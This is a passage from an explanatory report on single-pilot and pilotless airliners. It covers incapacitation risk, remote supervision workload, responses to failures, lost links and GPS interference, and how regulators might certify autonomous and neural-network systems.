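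If the only pilot collapses, the aircraft has to finish the flight by itself or under control from the ground. The report cites American accident data from the 1980s in which 32 cases of incapacitation in charter flying and similar operations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed safely in all 51 cases. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because accident records can omit single-pilot flights that ended safely.

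If an airliner's only pilot collapsed just after take-off or just before landing, automation would have to take over almost instantly. It might also need to choose an airport, fly there and land, as a system on some small aircraft already does when a passenger presses a button. An airliner with one pilot would therefore need most of the technology of a pilotless one. The pilot would mainly watch the automation, which people do poorly over long periods, and make decisions when something unexpected happened.

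SiPO is therefore closer to full autonomy than it appears. Unless the aircraft can safely finish every flight without its pilot, removing the second pilot leaves nobody to take over when the first is incapacitated. Once the aircraft can do this, the main reason to keep a pilot aboard is human judgment in unusual situations.

### One supervisor for several aircraft

Giving every aircraft its own remote pilot would move the job to the ground but do little to reduce staffing. Staffing would fall more if one person supervised several aircraft and helped only when needed. In 2026, NASA and Wisk, a company developing pilotless air taxis, simulated one ground operator supervising three aircraft on routes around the San Francisco Bay Area. A simulation can test how an operator handles the problems its designers include, but not how often real aircraft would need help at the same time.

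Suppose each of three aircraft needs the supervisor's full attention for 5 per cent of the time, or three minutes an hour. If their problems are independent, the chance that at least two need help at any given moment is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

This figure is an average over the whole flight. When one aircraft needs help, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the other two needs it too.

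Problems at a hub are not independent, because a thunderstorm or a change of wind can force every arriving aircraft to change its plans at once. If each aircraft needs help 30 per cent of the time during a storm, the chance that at least two need it at once rises to 22 per cent. When one aircraft needs help, there is then a 51 per cent chance that at least one other needs the supervisor too.

Average workload doesn't show how often several aircraft need help at once. If storms occur 10 per cent of the time, and each aircraft needs help 2.2 per cent of the time in calm weather and about 30 per cent of the time in storms, the overall average is still 5 per cent. But at least two aircraft need help at once 2.3 per cent of the time, about three times as often as if the rate were 5 per cent in all weather. About 94 per cent of these overlaps happen during storms.

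If several aircraft need the supervisor at once, the wait could become dangerous. Suppose a storm closes the airport, and each aircraft has enough fuel to wait for 30 minutes before it must divert, like the A320 in the earlier diversion example. If the supervisor needs six minutes to choose another airport, agree a route with controllers and send it to the aircraft, the third aircraft waits 12 minutes for its turn and burns 480 kilograms of fuel. A sixth aircraft would wait 30 minutes, using all its holding fuel before the supervisor could start on its diversion. Crews on board would also have to wait for the controller, but they could all choose airports at the same time.

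Software could prepare the diversions in advance, so the supervisor only had to approve them. This would shorten the queue, but it would also encourage a busy supervisor to approve a plan without checking it properly. If the software could choose reliably without approval, the aircraft would be closer to autonomous and the supervisor would matter less.

An airline could also reduce the overlap by giving each supervisor aircraft going to different cities. A storm in Chicago would then affect only one of the three. But the supervisor would have to follow the weather and traffic at several airports at once and deal with different controllers for each.

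Supervisors could instead share a larger group of aircraft. If 30 aircraft are approaching a hub and each needs help 5 per cent of the time, five supervisors can help all the aircraft that need it without delay 99 per cent of the time. At the storm rate of 30 per cent, the airline needs 15 supervisors, or one for every two aircraft. This is still far fewer than the 60 pilots aboard today, but the airline would have to either pay extra supervisors it needs only in bad weather or cut flights when a storm is forecast.

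Sharing works only if a supervisor can quickly understand an unfamiliar flight. For a normal shift change, Rutten and colleagues expect the new operator to watch the traffic for five to ten minutes and receive a briefing before taking over. An operator who took on an aircraft during an emergency would have less time. The supervisor would also depend on a data link, which can fail.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

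Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Suppose a long-haul aircraft makes 400 flights a year and each pilot flies 50 of them. The airline needs eight pilots for each crew position, so reducing the crew from three to two would save eight pilots per aircraft, or 400 across a fleet of 50. This would cut costs and help an airline that was short of pilots.

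Airlines would get this saving only if regulators let two pilots stay on duty for as long as three can now. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that these duty limits would change. They expect that without a change, airlines would pay for new systems and training but see no financial benefit. They assume that the number of flights would stay the same. eMCO would not help a congested airport land more aircraft, because both pilots would be back at the controls for the descent.

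Longer duty limits would also give pilots a reason not to call for help. If a flight is legal only because both pilots can sleep, waking one of them early could force the aircraft to land before its destination. Some pilots in the A350 experiment said they would have waited even longer on a real flight, and one called operational pressure the main reason for not waking the other pilot immediately.

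Airbus, which would sell the new cockpits, called eMCO an ambition for long-haul flights in a 2022 presentation. Its design aims included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing the risk of error, and allowing a safe toilet break. The researchers identified much the same problems, but Rutten and colleagues could not judge Airbus's solutions because manufacturers had not explained how the solutions would work.

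Pilots' unions oppose smaller crews. The American union ALPA called its 2019 white paper on the subject *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*. Unions also have members' jobs to protect, but researchers working for EASA independently raised similar concerns about incapacitation and cross-checking. Pilots in the A320 experiment added that junior pilots learn from experienced colleagues during quiet parts of a flight, and would have less chance to do so if one of the two were usually asleep.

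If a smaller crew proved less safe, passengers would bear most of the added risk, and they would share in the savings only if airlines cut fares. If a long-haul pilot costs an airline €200,000 a year and works on 50 flights, removing that pilot saves €4,000 a flight, or about €13 per passenger on an aircraft carrying 300.

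## What happens when something fails and no pilot is aboard?

When something fails on a pilotless aircraft, no pilot is on board to improvise, so the aircraft needs either a prepared response or a remote pilot who can act in time. At a congested airport, the response also affects every aircraft waiting behind the one with the failure.

### An engine or system failure

The steps are much the same with and without a pilot aboard, but different people or systems carry them out.

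| Step | Two pilots aboard | No pilot aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | One pilot flies while the other deals with the fault | Flight-control software flies |
| Identify the fault | The pilots compare instruments and agree before shutting anything down | Software compares sensors; the remote pilot checks if there is time |
| Choose an airport | The captain decides | The remote pilot decides, or the aircraft does |
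| Warn the controller | Radio call | Remote pilot, digital message or recorded voice |
| Clear the runway | The crew taxis off if the aircraft is fit to move | The aircraft taxis off, or ground staff tow it |

The aircraft must handle the first response to a failure itself, because a remote pilot would respond too late. It must also choose where to land if the link fails or there is no time to consult the remote pilot. The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 had hardly any time to consult anyone about where to land. People aboard also notice things that sensors miss, such as a smell of smoke or fuel streaming from a wing. A pilotless airliner would need a way for its cabin crew to report these.

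### The first real emergency autoland

The aircraft electronics maker Garmin sells a system called Autoland for small aircraft. Unlike an airliner's autoland, it can choose an airport, fly there and land without help. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in service on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) includes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The twin-engine turboprop had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and flew the aircraft there.

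Neither pilot was incapacitated, but they were in cloud and icing conditions above mountains, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. The system could only be fully on or fully off. They decided to leave it on, monitor it and take over if it malfunctioned.

The system nevertheless broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. Another pilot heard one of the crew report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, then heard nothing more from him. The FAA's statement, carried by ABC News (2025), also mentions lost communication with controllers. The broadcasts misinformed the tower about the crew, but they named a runway and gave 19 minutes' notice of the landing.

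The tower controller told one pilot to make a full stop and cleared the King Air to land on any runway. When the King Air was two miles out, the controller told another pilot that the airport was closed and instructed them to hold, but gave no reopening time. Autoland brakes the aircraft to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines. If nobody aboard can restart them, the runway stays blocked until a tug arrives.

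Autoland chose the airport itself, so it acted autonomously rather than just automatically. But this was only one landing, and two pilots were ready to take over. More aircraft now carry Autoland, including the Phenom 300EV, a small business jet that regulators in Brazil, the United States and the EU certified by August 2026, according to AIAA's *Embraer’s Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Secures FAA, EASA, ANAC Certification* (2026).

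### Emergency landings that avoid other traffic

Near a hub, an aircraft in trouble should also avoid the busiest traffic if it can. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) tests software that plans a route that does this for a Cessna 182 whose only engine has failed near Washington.

The planner's map divides the airspace into 9,000 cells, with an estimate of how busy each one is based on flights recorded on 29 January 2025. It also includes helicopter routes and no-fly zones from charts. The planner ranks six airports, giving most weight to how easily the aircraft can glide there and marking down those with commercial or military traffic. It then searches for a route with little exposure to other traffic, counting one second in the busiest airspace the same as two seconds in airspace half as busy.

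Tekaslan and Atkins tested the new planner on 1,000 simulated emergencies that started at different points, and compared it with a simpler method that joins turns and straight lines. Both found routes in 975 cases. The new planner's route had less exposure in 621 of these, about the same in 259, and more in 95. Average exposure was 3.9 seconds with the new planner and 8.1 seconds with the simpler method.

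The planner took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop when its first choice of airport worked, and 15.7 seconds across all cases, including those that needed another airport. A Cessna gliding at 90 knots loses roughly 17 feet a second, so it would descend about 270 feet in 15.7 seconds. The slowest calculation took more than four minutes. An aircraft would therefore need the simpler method, which finishes in under a second, as a fallback.

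In a second set of 1,000 cases, the planner also tried to avoid flying over people. Its routes had a lower combined risk than the other method's in 72 per cent of the cases that both solved. But these aims can conflict. In one case, the planner kept the aircraft away from other traffic by sending it over much more densely populated areas.

The traffic data came from one afternoon and evening and did not change during the simulated emergencies. The tests also assumed a steady, known wind and at least one airport within reach. Of the first 1,000 emergencies, 278 ended at Reagan National, the area's busy city airport. Tekaslan and Atkins expect controllers to stop other traffic there, so the runway would close to other flights even if a good route reduced disruption in the air.

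### A lost link

If a crewed airliner's radio fails, the pilots set a transponder code that tells controllers so. They then follow published rules, and they can still see the runway and any light signals from the tower. Lost link is more serious, because the aircraft loses contact with the person who commands it. A typical recovery would go like this:

1. The aircraft waits briefly, in case the link returns.
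2. It changes its transponder code to 7400, which identifies a lost link.
3. It follows a plan loaded before departure. According to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, the plan should include a route, altitudes and holding points, as well as places to end the flight if recovery is impossible.
4. The remote pilot telephones the controllers, who move other traffic out of the way.
5. The aircraft lands by itself, unless the link returns and the remote pilot takes over again.

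The aircraft must decide alone when to stop waiting and whether the stored plan is still safe. A thunderstorm may now cover the route, or the airport may have changed its landing direction. At 140 knots, the aircraft travels 1.2 nautical miles during a 30-second wait, almost a quarter of a five-mile final approach.

If an aircraft has lost contact with its remote pilot but already has clearance to land, continuing is usually the better choice, since a go-around would send it back into the traffic with no one in command. It might still receive the controller's radio, however, and software that recognised "go around" would then let the controller stop the landing.

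*UAS in the Airspace* (2022), a review of research on pilotless aircraft, lists a link failure on the final approach as an open problem, because controllers must also guide other aircraft in to land. If they had to keep the approach clear for ten minutes while the pilotless aircraft held and returned for another approach, a runway handling 42.2 arrivals an hour would lose about seven landings.

This loss would be smaller if controllers could predict what each aircraft would do. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, written at an earlier stage of the technology, notes that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made the aircraft harder for controllers to anticipate. An airport could instead publish standard lost-link routes. Each aircraft would also need its own altitude or holding point, because one failed satellite or ground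 station could cut off many aircraft at once, and they would otherwise all fly to the same place.

### Jammed or false satellite signals

Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming drowns them out, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that make the aircraft calculate the wrong position. Crews normally notice jamming immediately, but spoofing may not trigger any warning.

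IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, reports how often aircraft lost GPS, the American satellite system:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

These figures come from aircraft equipment rather than voluntary reports, but IATA is still developing a way to count spoofing in the same data. According to IATA (2026), reports of spoofing rose by 193 per cent and reports of jamming by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, though some of that increase may reflect better reporting. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites a researcher's estimate that interference affects around 900 flights a day.

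GPS interference is worst near conflict zones. *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025) reports that six countries around the Baltic counted 122,600 affected flights in the first four months of 2025. Some aircraft did not regain satellite navigation until they landed. IATA also found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover. An aircraft could therefore fly through interference over the Baltic and still have no satellite navigation when it reached a hub well outside the affected area.

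On the evening of 9 November 2026, interference also affected about 50 aircraft over the Netherlands for around 20 minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Seven were heading for Amsterdam's busy Schiphol airport. A KLM crew lost both satellite navigation systems, and two minutes later a Lufthansa crew reported losing one of theirs, then the other (Infostart's *Több tucat utasszállító gépnél lépett fel váratlan navigációs zavar egyszerre* (2026)). Controllers gave the seven extra instructions and all landed safely, according to Up in the Sky's *KLM-piloot meldt gps-storing tijdens nadering Schiphol* (2026). Dutch air traffic control thinks jamming was the likely cause, but investigators had not established its source.

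A crew that suspects interference with satellite navigation checks the aircraft's position against its inertial sensors and ground radio beacons. The crew then tells the controller, asks for headings if necessary, and switches to an approach that does not need satellites. A pilotless aircraft can also fly a heading, but its software must first determine which position is correct. A remote pilot may not be able to help, because the screen on the ground could show the same false position.

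Inertial sensors are a good check in cruise, but if they drifted by two nautical miles an hour, the position error after 20 minutes would be about 1,200 metres, too large for a landing.

False signals can also trigger warnings to climb away from terrain. Pilots sometimes switch these warnings off when they know the aircraft is at a safe height, but Hunt quotes the head of an international pilots' federation who fears that crews will stop trusting the warnings. A pilotless aircraft could climb into other traffic if it obeyed every false warning, or hit a mountain if it ignored a real one. Checking the warning against a radar altimeter would help, but not if the ground rises steeply ahead.

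Interference can disrupt several systems at once, including position broadcasts. IATA lists the loss of satellite communications and of digital messages to controllers among the possible effects, so interference could also cause a lost link. In May 2026, military jamming cut an air ambulance's position broadcasts over New Mexico to about one a minute, according to AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in Fatal King Air Crash* (2026). The crew asked for a heading, and controllers got the military to stop jamming. The aircraft later hit a mountain at night, killing all four aboard, but the preliminary report does not identify a cause or link the crash to the jamming.

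At 140 knots, an aircraft travels 2.3 nautical miles in a minute. Interval management and much of detect and avoid rely on frequent position broadcasts, so they would be of little use on a busy approach if each aircraft broadcast its position only once a minute.

If satellite guidance fails, aircraft can land using older ground-based aids. When false signals affected satellite-guided approaches to one runway at Delhi, flights continued on other runways with ground-based navigation, according to Telegraph India's *Flights near Delhi airport hit by surge in GPS spoofing*. But an airport that had come to rely on satellite landings in fog would have to protect its radio beams again, which in the earlier example would cut its rate from 37 landings an hour to 25.2. The ground equipment can also be out of service. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) attributes delays at Brussels partly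 to poor visibility and work on one runway's landing beam.

### A blocked runway or a control-centre outage

When a runway closes, crews near the ground go around and those further out wait. Each crew tells the controller when its fuel will force it to divert. A pilotless aircraft would normally request its remote pilot's approval to divert, but its software has to make the decision if the aircraft reaches its fuel limit before a reply arrives.

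Sometimes pilots discover the problem. In September 2025, several crews reported a drone near Schiphol, and one captain said it had passed 50 metres from his aircraft. The airport closed the runway for almost an hour and moved traffic to a neighbouring one (TVN24's *Dron nad lotniskiem w Holandii. Zamknięto jeden z pasów*). Police found neither the drone nor its operator. To provide the same warning, pilotless aircraft would have to recognise an object that small and report it.

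Airports without a spare runway have fewer options. In April 2026, EUROCONTROL recorded high delays at Athens when an aircraft incident left the airport with a single runway.

In a control-centre outage, the runway is clear but nobody can issue clearances. Crews continue on their last clearance, try other frequencies and watch for traffic. They can also agree on an order by radio, as pilots do at airports without a tower. Pilotless aircraft would need a stored rule, such as one under which those already cleared to land continue, while the others hold at separate altitudes and then leave for different airports. Each aircraft would have to determine on its own which group it was in and when to leave.

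If a central computer normally set the landing order, every aircraft could keep a copy of the latest order. But the copy would be out of date as soon as one aircraft went around, so the aircraft behind it would still have to detect the change themselves.

### Redundancy and shared faults

Aircraft survive most equipment failures because they carry spares. If a computer has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and three computers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. The calculation changes if some faults affect all of them together:

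chance that all three fail ≈ p³ + β × p

If an aircraft has three identical computers, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If just 1 per cent of failures have a common cause that disables all three, that chance rises to about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Adding a fourth identical computer would hardly reduce it.

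The KLM crew's two receivers protected the aircraft if one broke, but both needed the same signals. Inertial sensors and ground radio are better backups because they work differently. Designers also use different processors and software for critical functions, although separate teams can still make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification.

A software fault can affect every aircraft that runs the same software. Suppose 20 aircraft are approaching a hub in unusual weather, and each crew has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging it. If the crews' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five crews misjudge it is about one in 730,000. If the aircraft instead fly themselves with identical software that gets 1 per cent of such situations wrong, all 20 may make the same mistake one time in 100. The average number of mistakes is the same, but controllers could help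 one aircraft much more easily than 20.

Pilots' errors are partly correlated, because crews share training and may see the same misleading display. But crews kept control in all 13 earlier cases that resembled Air France 447. The two 737 MAX crashes, less than five months apart, showed that one design fault can cause repeated crashes, and regulators grounded the type worldwide. If a hub depended on one type of autonomous aircraft, a similar grounding would remove much of its traffic overnight. One advantage of software is that a tested correction can fix the whole fleet, while each pilot has to learn separately.

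An attacker could deliberately cause the same fault in many aircraft. Corrupting a software update could affect every aircraft that installed it, and breaking into a control station could let the attacker send commands to all the aircraft it served. A crew on board could ignore a strange instruction or disconnect the link, but it might not be able to override corrupted flight-control software, just as the captain of Qantas 72 could not override a faulty command.

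A pilotless aircraft must check whether a command is genuine and safe. Encryption and digital signatures can show which control station sent it, but not whether an intruder is using that station. The aircraft could reject any command that would fly it into terrain or leave it short of fuel. An order to leave the approach and land elsewhere is harder to judge, because it might come from an attacker or from a remote pilot who knows that the runway is blocked. An attacker might also block the link, which would force the aircraft onto its lost-link plan and disrupt the airport even though the attacker never controlled the aircraft.

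### What a failure costs in capacity

In the earlier runway example, better precision raised the rate from 38.5 landings an hour to 42.2, a gain of 3.7. Over a 16-hour day, this is worth about 59 landings. A 30-minute closure costs about 21:

gain per day = 3.7 × 16 ≈ 59

loss per closure = 42.2 × 0.5 ≈ 21

One closure therefore removes more than a third of the day's gain, and three would remove all of it. Crewed aircraft also cause closures, so only the additional ones should be attributed to removing the pilot. If pilotless aircraft caused one extra closure every ten days, the average loss would be just two landings a day.

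This comparison ignores knock-on delay, which can be much larger. If aircraft keep arriving at 42.2 an hour, the runway has no spare capacity after it reopens. The first aircraft in the queue waits 30 minutes, and so does every later one until demand falls. An A320 with only enough fuel to wait 30 minutes, as in the earlier diversion example, would have none left for further delay.

The schedule therefore matters as much as the landing rate. If the runway can handle 42.2 arrivals an hour and airlines schedule 40, a 30-minute closure leaves 20 aircraft waiting, and the queue takes about nine hours to clear. If airlines schedule only 36, the queue clears in less than three hours, and total delay falls from 96 aircraft-hours to 31. An airport can use each landing slot gained through better precision either to schedule another flight or to recover faster, but not both.

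### Why tighter spacing leaves less room

Suppose a landing aircraft is due to leave the runway after 55 seconds but stops on it instead. The table shows how close the next aircraft is at that moment, if it is flying at 140 knots on a normal descent.

| Spacing in the earlier example | Planned gap | Time until the next aircraft reaches the runway | Its height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 38.5 landings an hour | 93.6 seconds | 39 seconds | About 530 feet |
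| More precise, 42.2 an hour | 85.3 seconds | 30 seconds | About 430 feet |
| More precise with a smaller minimum, 49.6 an hour | 72.5 seconds | 17 seconds | About 270 feet |

An aircraft can go around from any of these heights. But at the tightest spacing, the controller or the aircraft has less than half as long to recognise the problem as at the original spacing. A half-minute delay in a satellite link or in a busy supervisor's response would use up all of that time.

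The aircraft that goes around has to rejoin the queue, and controllers have to find 77 seconds to fit it in at the minimum separation. With the original buffer of 16.5 seconds, they could take this time from five gaps, although this would leave aircraft no margin for arriving early. With the smaller buffer of 8.2 seconds, they would need ten gaps and would have to adjust the speeds of twice as many aircraft.

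Controllers could leave some landing slots empty for returning aircraft, but leaving four empty each hour would cancel the gain of 3.7 landings an hour.

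## How could a pilotless airliner be shown to be safe?

A company that wanted to sell a pilotless airliner would have to convince a regulator that equipment failures would almost never cause a crash. Regulators have a method for judging this on ordinary airliners, but it relies on the crew to deal with many failures. A pilotless airliner would probably also use neural networks, for example to recognise vehicles on a runway, and the usual way of checking aircraft software doesn't suit them.

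### Failure classes and the one-in-a-billion target

Engineers list the ways each system could fail and sort them by how bad the result would be. The worse the result, the less often it may happen. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes five hazard classes for airliners, each with a matching level of assurance for the software. The table adds the limits that American and European regulators normally apply.

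| Class | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
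| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Regulators call a failure that meets the strictest limit "extremely improbable", as in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017). A single fault must also never be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from rough arithmetic. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the risk equally among them, so the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft.

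Software needs a different approach because it doesn't wear out. A programming mistake gives the same wrong result whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, as happened on Qantas 72. Regulators therefore ask the manufacturer to follow a strict development process, usually the standard DO-178C, rather than to give a failure rate for the program. Engineers break each requirement for the aircraft into more detailed ones, write code to meet them, and test the code against them. They also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, so that the software does nothing unplanned. At level A, the tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome.

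### What changes without a crew

The definitions in the table assume a crew. A major failure, for example, is one that gives the pilots much more to do. With no pilots aboard, the same failure could be harmless or catastrophic.

When manufacturers decide how serious a failure is, they may also assume that the crew will respond correctly if the problem is obvious and the right action needs no exceptional skill. Regulators don't require them to estimate how often crews would respond wrongly, which can make a design look safer than it is. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had classed an unintended nose-down command from the software as a major failure in normal flight, because it expected pilots to recognise and counter it within seconds.

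Embraer's automatic take-off system also relies on pilots, since it disengages after a fault and leaves them to lift the nose. If this happened on one take-off in 100,000, and pilots failed to cope one time in 10,000, one take-off in a billion would end in a crash. With nobody to take over, as many as one in 100,000 could crash, or 350 a year if the world's airlines made 35 million flights. Luis Carlos Affonso told FlightGlobal that failures of the system were "extremely improbable". On a pilotless aircraft, every disengagement at the wrong moment would have to be extremely improbable, including those that a pilot would barely notice.

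A remote pilot could deal with some slower failures, but the safety calculation would then have to include the data link. If a failure that needs the remote pilot happens once in 100,000 hours, and the link is down for one-thousandth of the time, the failure will happen with the link down once in 100 million hours. That rate is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure, even if the remote pilot never makes a mistake.

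### Three billion hours of testing

The obvious way to show that an aircraft rarely fails is to fly it and count the failures. If failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs enough hours that an aircraft with that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

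T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion hours would require about three billion hours of testing without a failure. If one failure occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Flying three billion hours would take a hundred test aircraft 7,500 years if each flew 4,000 hours a year. Even the world's airlines together would need about 43 years, if they make 35 million flights a year averaging two hours each, for a total of 70 million hours a year.

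Manufacturers already show that today's airliners are safe without testing them for three billion hours. They combine several kinds of evidence, each of which covers a gap that flight testing leaves.

Analysis lets engineers calculate a very small probability from larger ones that they can measure. Showing that a component fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 units on a test bench can complete in about four months. If an aircraft carries two such components and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Shared faults can make a double failure far more likely, as with the three identical computers in the earlier example. Engineers would need much stronger evidence of independence for a pilotless airliner, because pilots often provide the one backup that works differently from the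 equipment.

Simulation lets engineers skip the uneventful flight hours. Suppose a sensor fault happens once in 100,000 hours. To keep crashes from this fault within the limit, the aircraft must mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times. About 30,000 simulated faults with no crash would show this with 95 per cent confidence. If each simulation takes ten minutes and 100 run at once, the test takes 50 hours. But a simulation contains only the faults its designers thought of. A simulation run before Qantas 72 would have revealed the problem with the flight-control software only if it had included two false readings 1.2 seconds apart.

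Service history can reveal faults that nobody thought of. An airline could run the new software on crewed flights without connecting it to the controls, and compare its decisions with those of the pilots. On 1,000 airliners flying 3,500 hours a year, a year without a dangerous decision would support an upper limit of about one dangerous decision per 1.2 million hours. However, once the pilots act differently from the software, the flight no longer shows what the software's choice would have led to. Updating the software also weakens the evidence, since a correction can introduce a new fault.

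### Why neural networks are hard to certify

Engineers train a neural network on examples, adjusting thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down how the network should reach its answer. The FAA explains that this breaks the chain of requirements that aircraft certification relies on. A designer can require a camera system to recognise a fire truck, but can't work out from that requirement what any particular weight should be, or trace a weight back to it.

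Ordinary code tests also reveal little about a neural network. The program that runs it mostly multiplies and adds, so a handful of images may exercise nearly every line. The tests could therefore meet the usual measure of completeness even if the network still failed to recognise trucks at night. When analysing possible failures, an engineer can list the ways a valve might stick, but the FAA warns that it may be impossible to identify every way a network could go wrong.

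The FAA calls an AI system that stays fixed in service "learned AI" and one that continues to change "learning AI". A manufacturer can test each version of a fixed network before it flies. If a network changes in service, the version flying may no longer be the one the regulator approved, and the FAA treats the assurance of such systems as a research topic.

Machine learning can also help design systems that don't run a neural network on the aircraft. The FAA says the latest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning, whereas earlier versions used rules based on chosen scenarios.

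### Limiting where the network may operate

A manufacturer can make it easier to show that a neural network is safe by restricting the conditions in which the aircraft may use it, which engineers call the operational design domain. For example, a runway-recognition system might be approved only for daylight, dry weather and a list of surveyed runways. Engineers still have to show that the training and test data cover those conditions well.

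Ten conditions with five settings each, such as sun angle, rain and runway markings, produce almost 10 million combinations. Testing each condition separately may miss a problem that appears only when three of them occur together. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work on building datasets that stay within the permitted domain and on finding unintended behaviour before a system enters service.

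Limits like these would cause problems at a congested airport. A system approved only for clear weather would be unusable in bad weather, when the airport has the least spare capacity. An aircraft could also take off in clear weather and arrive in heavy rain, so it would need another way to land.

### Adding a simple monitor

Another approach is to let the network do the difficult work while a much simpler program monitors it and takes over if necessary. Suppose a network uses a camera to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The monitor could compare this estimate with satellite navigation and a radar altimeter, and trigger a go-around if they differed by more than a few metres. Because the monitor would follow a few fixed rules, engineers could certify it in the normal way.

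If the network made a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours and the monitor missed one mistake in 10,000, a dangerous mistake would go uncaught once in a billion hours. The rates multiply like this only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. A monitor that relied on the same camera as the network might miss the mistakes the network makes in fog.

Monitoring whether a runway is clear is harder. At LaGuardia, the trucks had no transponders and the airport's radar could not distinguish all of them, so a simple monitor would have had no reliable data to compare with the camera image. Another kind of monitor could check whether the camera image resembled those used in training, and flag the network's output as unreliable if it did not. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies monitoring to vision-guided landings. However,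 the network can still misinterpret an image that resembles its training images.

The monitor also needs something safe to switch to. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, the monitor triggers a "minimum risk maneuver" when conditions move outside those tested. A self-driving car may be able to stop at the roadside, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so its backup must be able to complete the flight without the network. If a conventional system can do this safely in all conditions, safety no longer depends on the network, though the network may still improve efficiency. Otherwise, the network itself has to meet the catastrophic limit.

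### Statistical guarantees

Testing a network on simulated images is far faster than test-flying an aircraft, so statistical testing looks more promising for software than for a whole aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes calculating in advance how many samples are needed to show a failure rate of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a limit on how far a sample's failure rate is likely to be from the true rate.

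The choice of formula makes an enormous difference. If Hoeffding's inequality has to give a margin of one in a billion, it requires:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The formula used above for flight hours is much better suited to rare failures. If no failures appear, it needs only 4.6 billion samples, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

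Even so, a camera that supplies ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a network that misreads one image in a billion would make an error about every 28,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion hours. A single misread image usually does no harm, because another follows a tenth of a second later. But successive images look alike, so a network that misreads one is likely to misread the next few as well.

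The guarantee also covers only images like those in the test. If simulated rain looks different from real rain, a test on billions of simulated images gives little evidence of how the system would perform on a real approach in a storm. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review that found that no single method works at every level of risk. Mathematical proof, monitoring during operation, and restrictions on the system's design each meet only some of the certification objectives, so a manufacturer would have to combine them.

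### What regulators have written so far

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions.
- Level 1 helps a person to understand a situation or decide what to do.
- Level 2 makes some decisions or takes some actions while a person oversees it.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

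A pilotless airliner that could choose its own course of action would fall under EASA's Level 3. EASA's March 2024 guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, the agency proposed a new version that also explores Level 3, including operations in which the person using the system is remote or absent. Consultation closed on 12 August. The new version would guide companies and regulators but would not permit flights without a crew.

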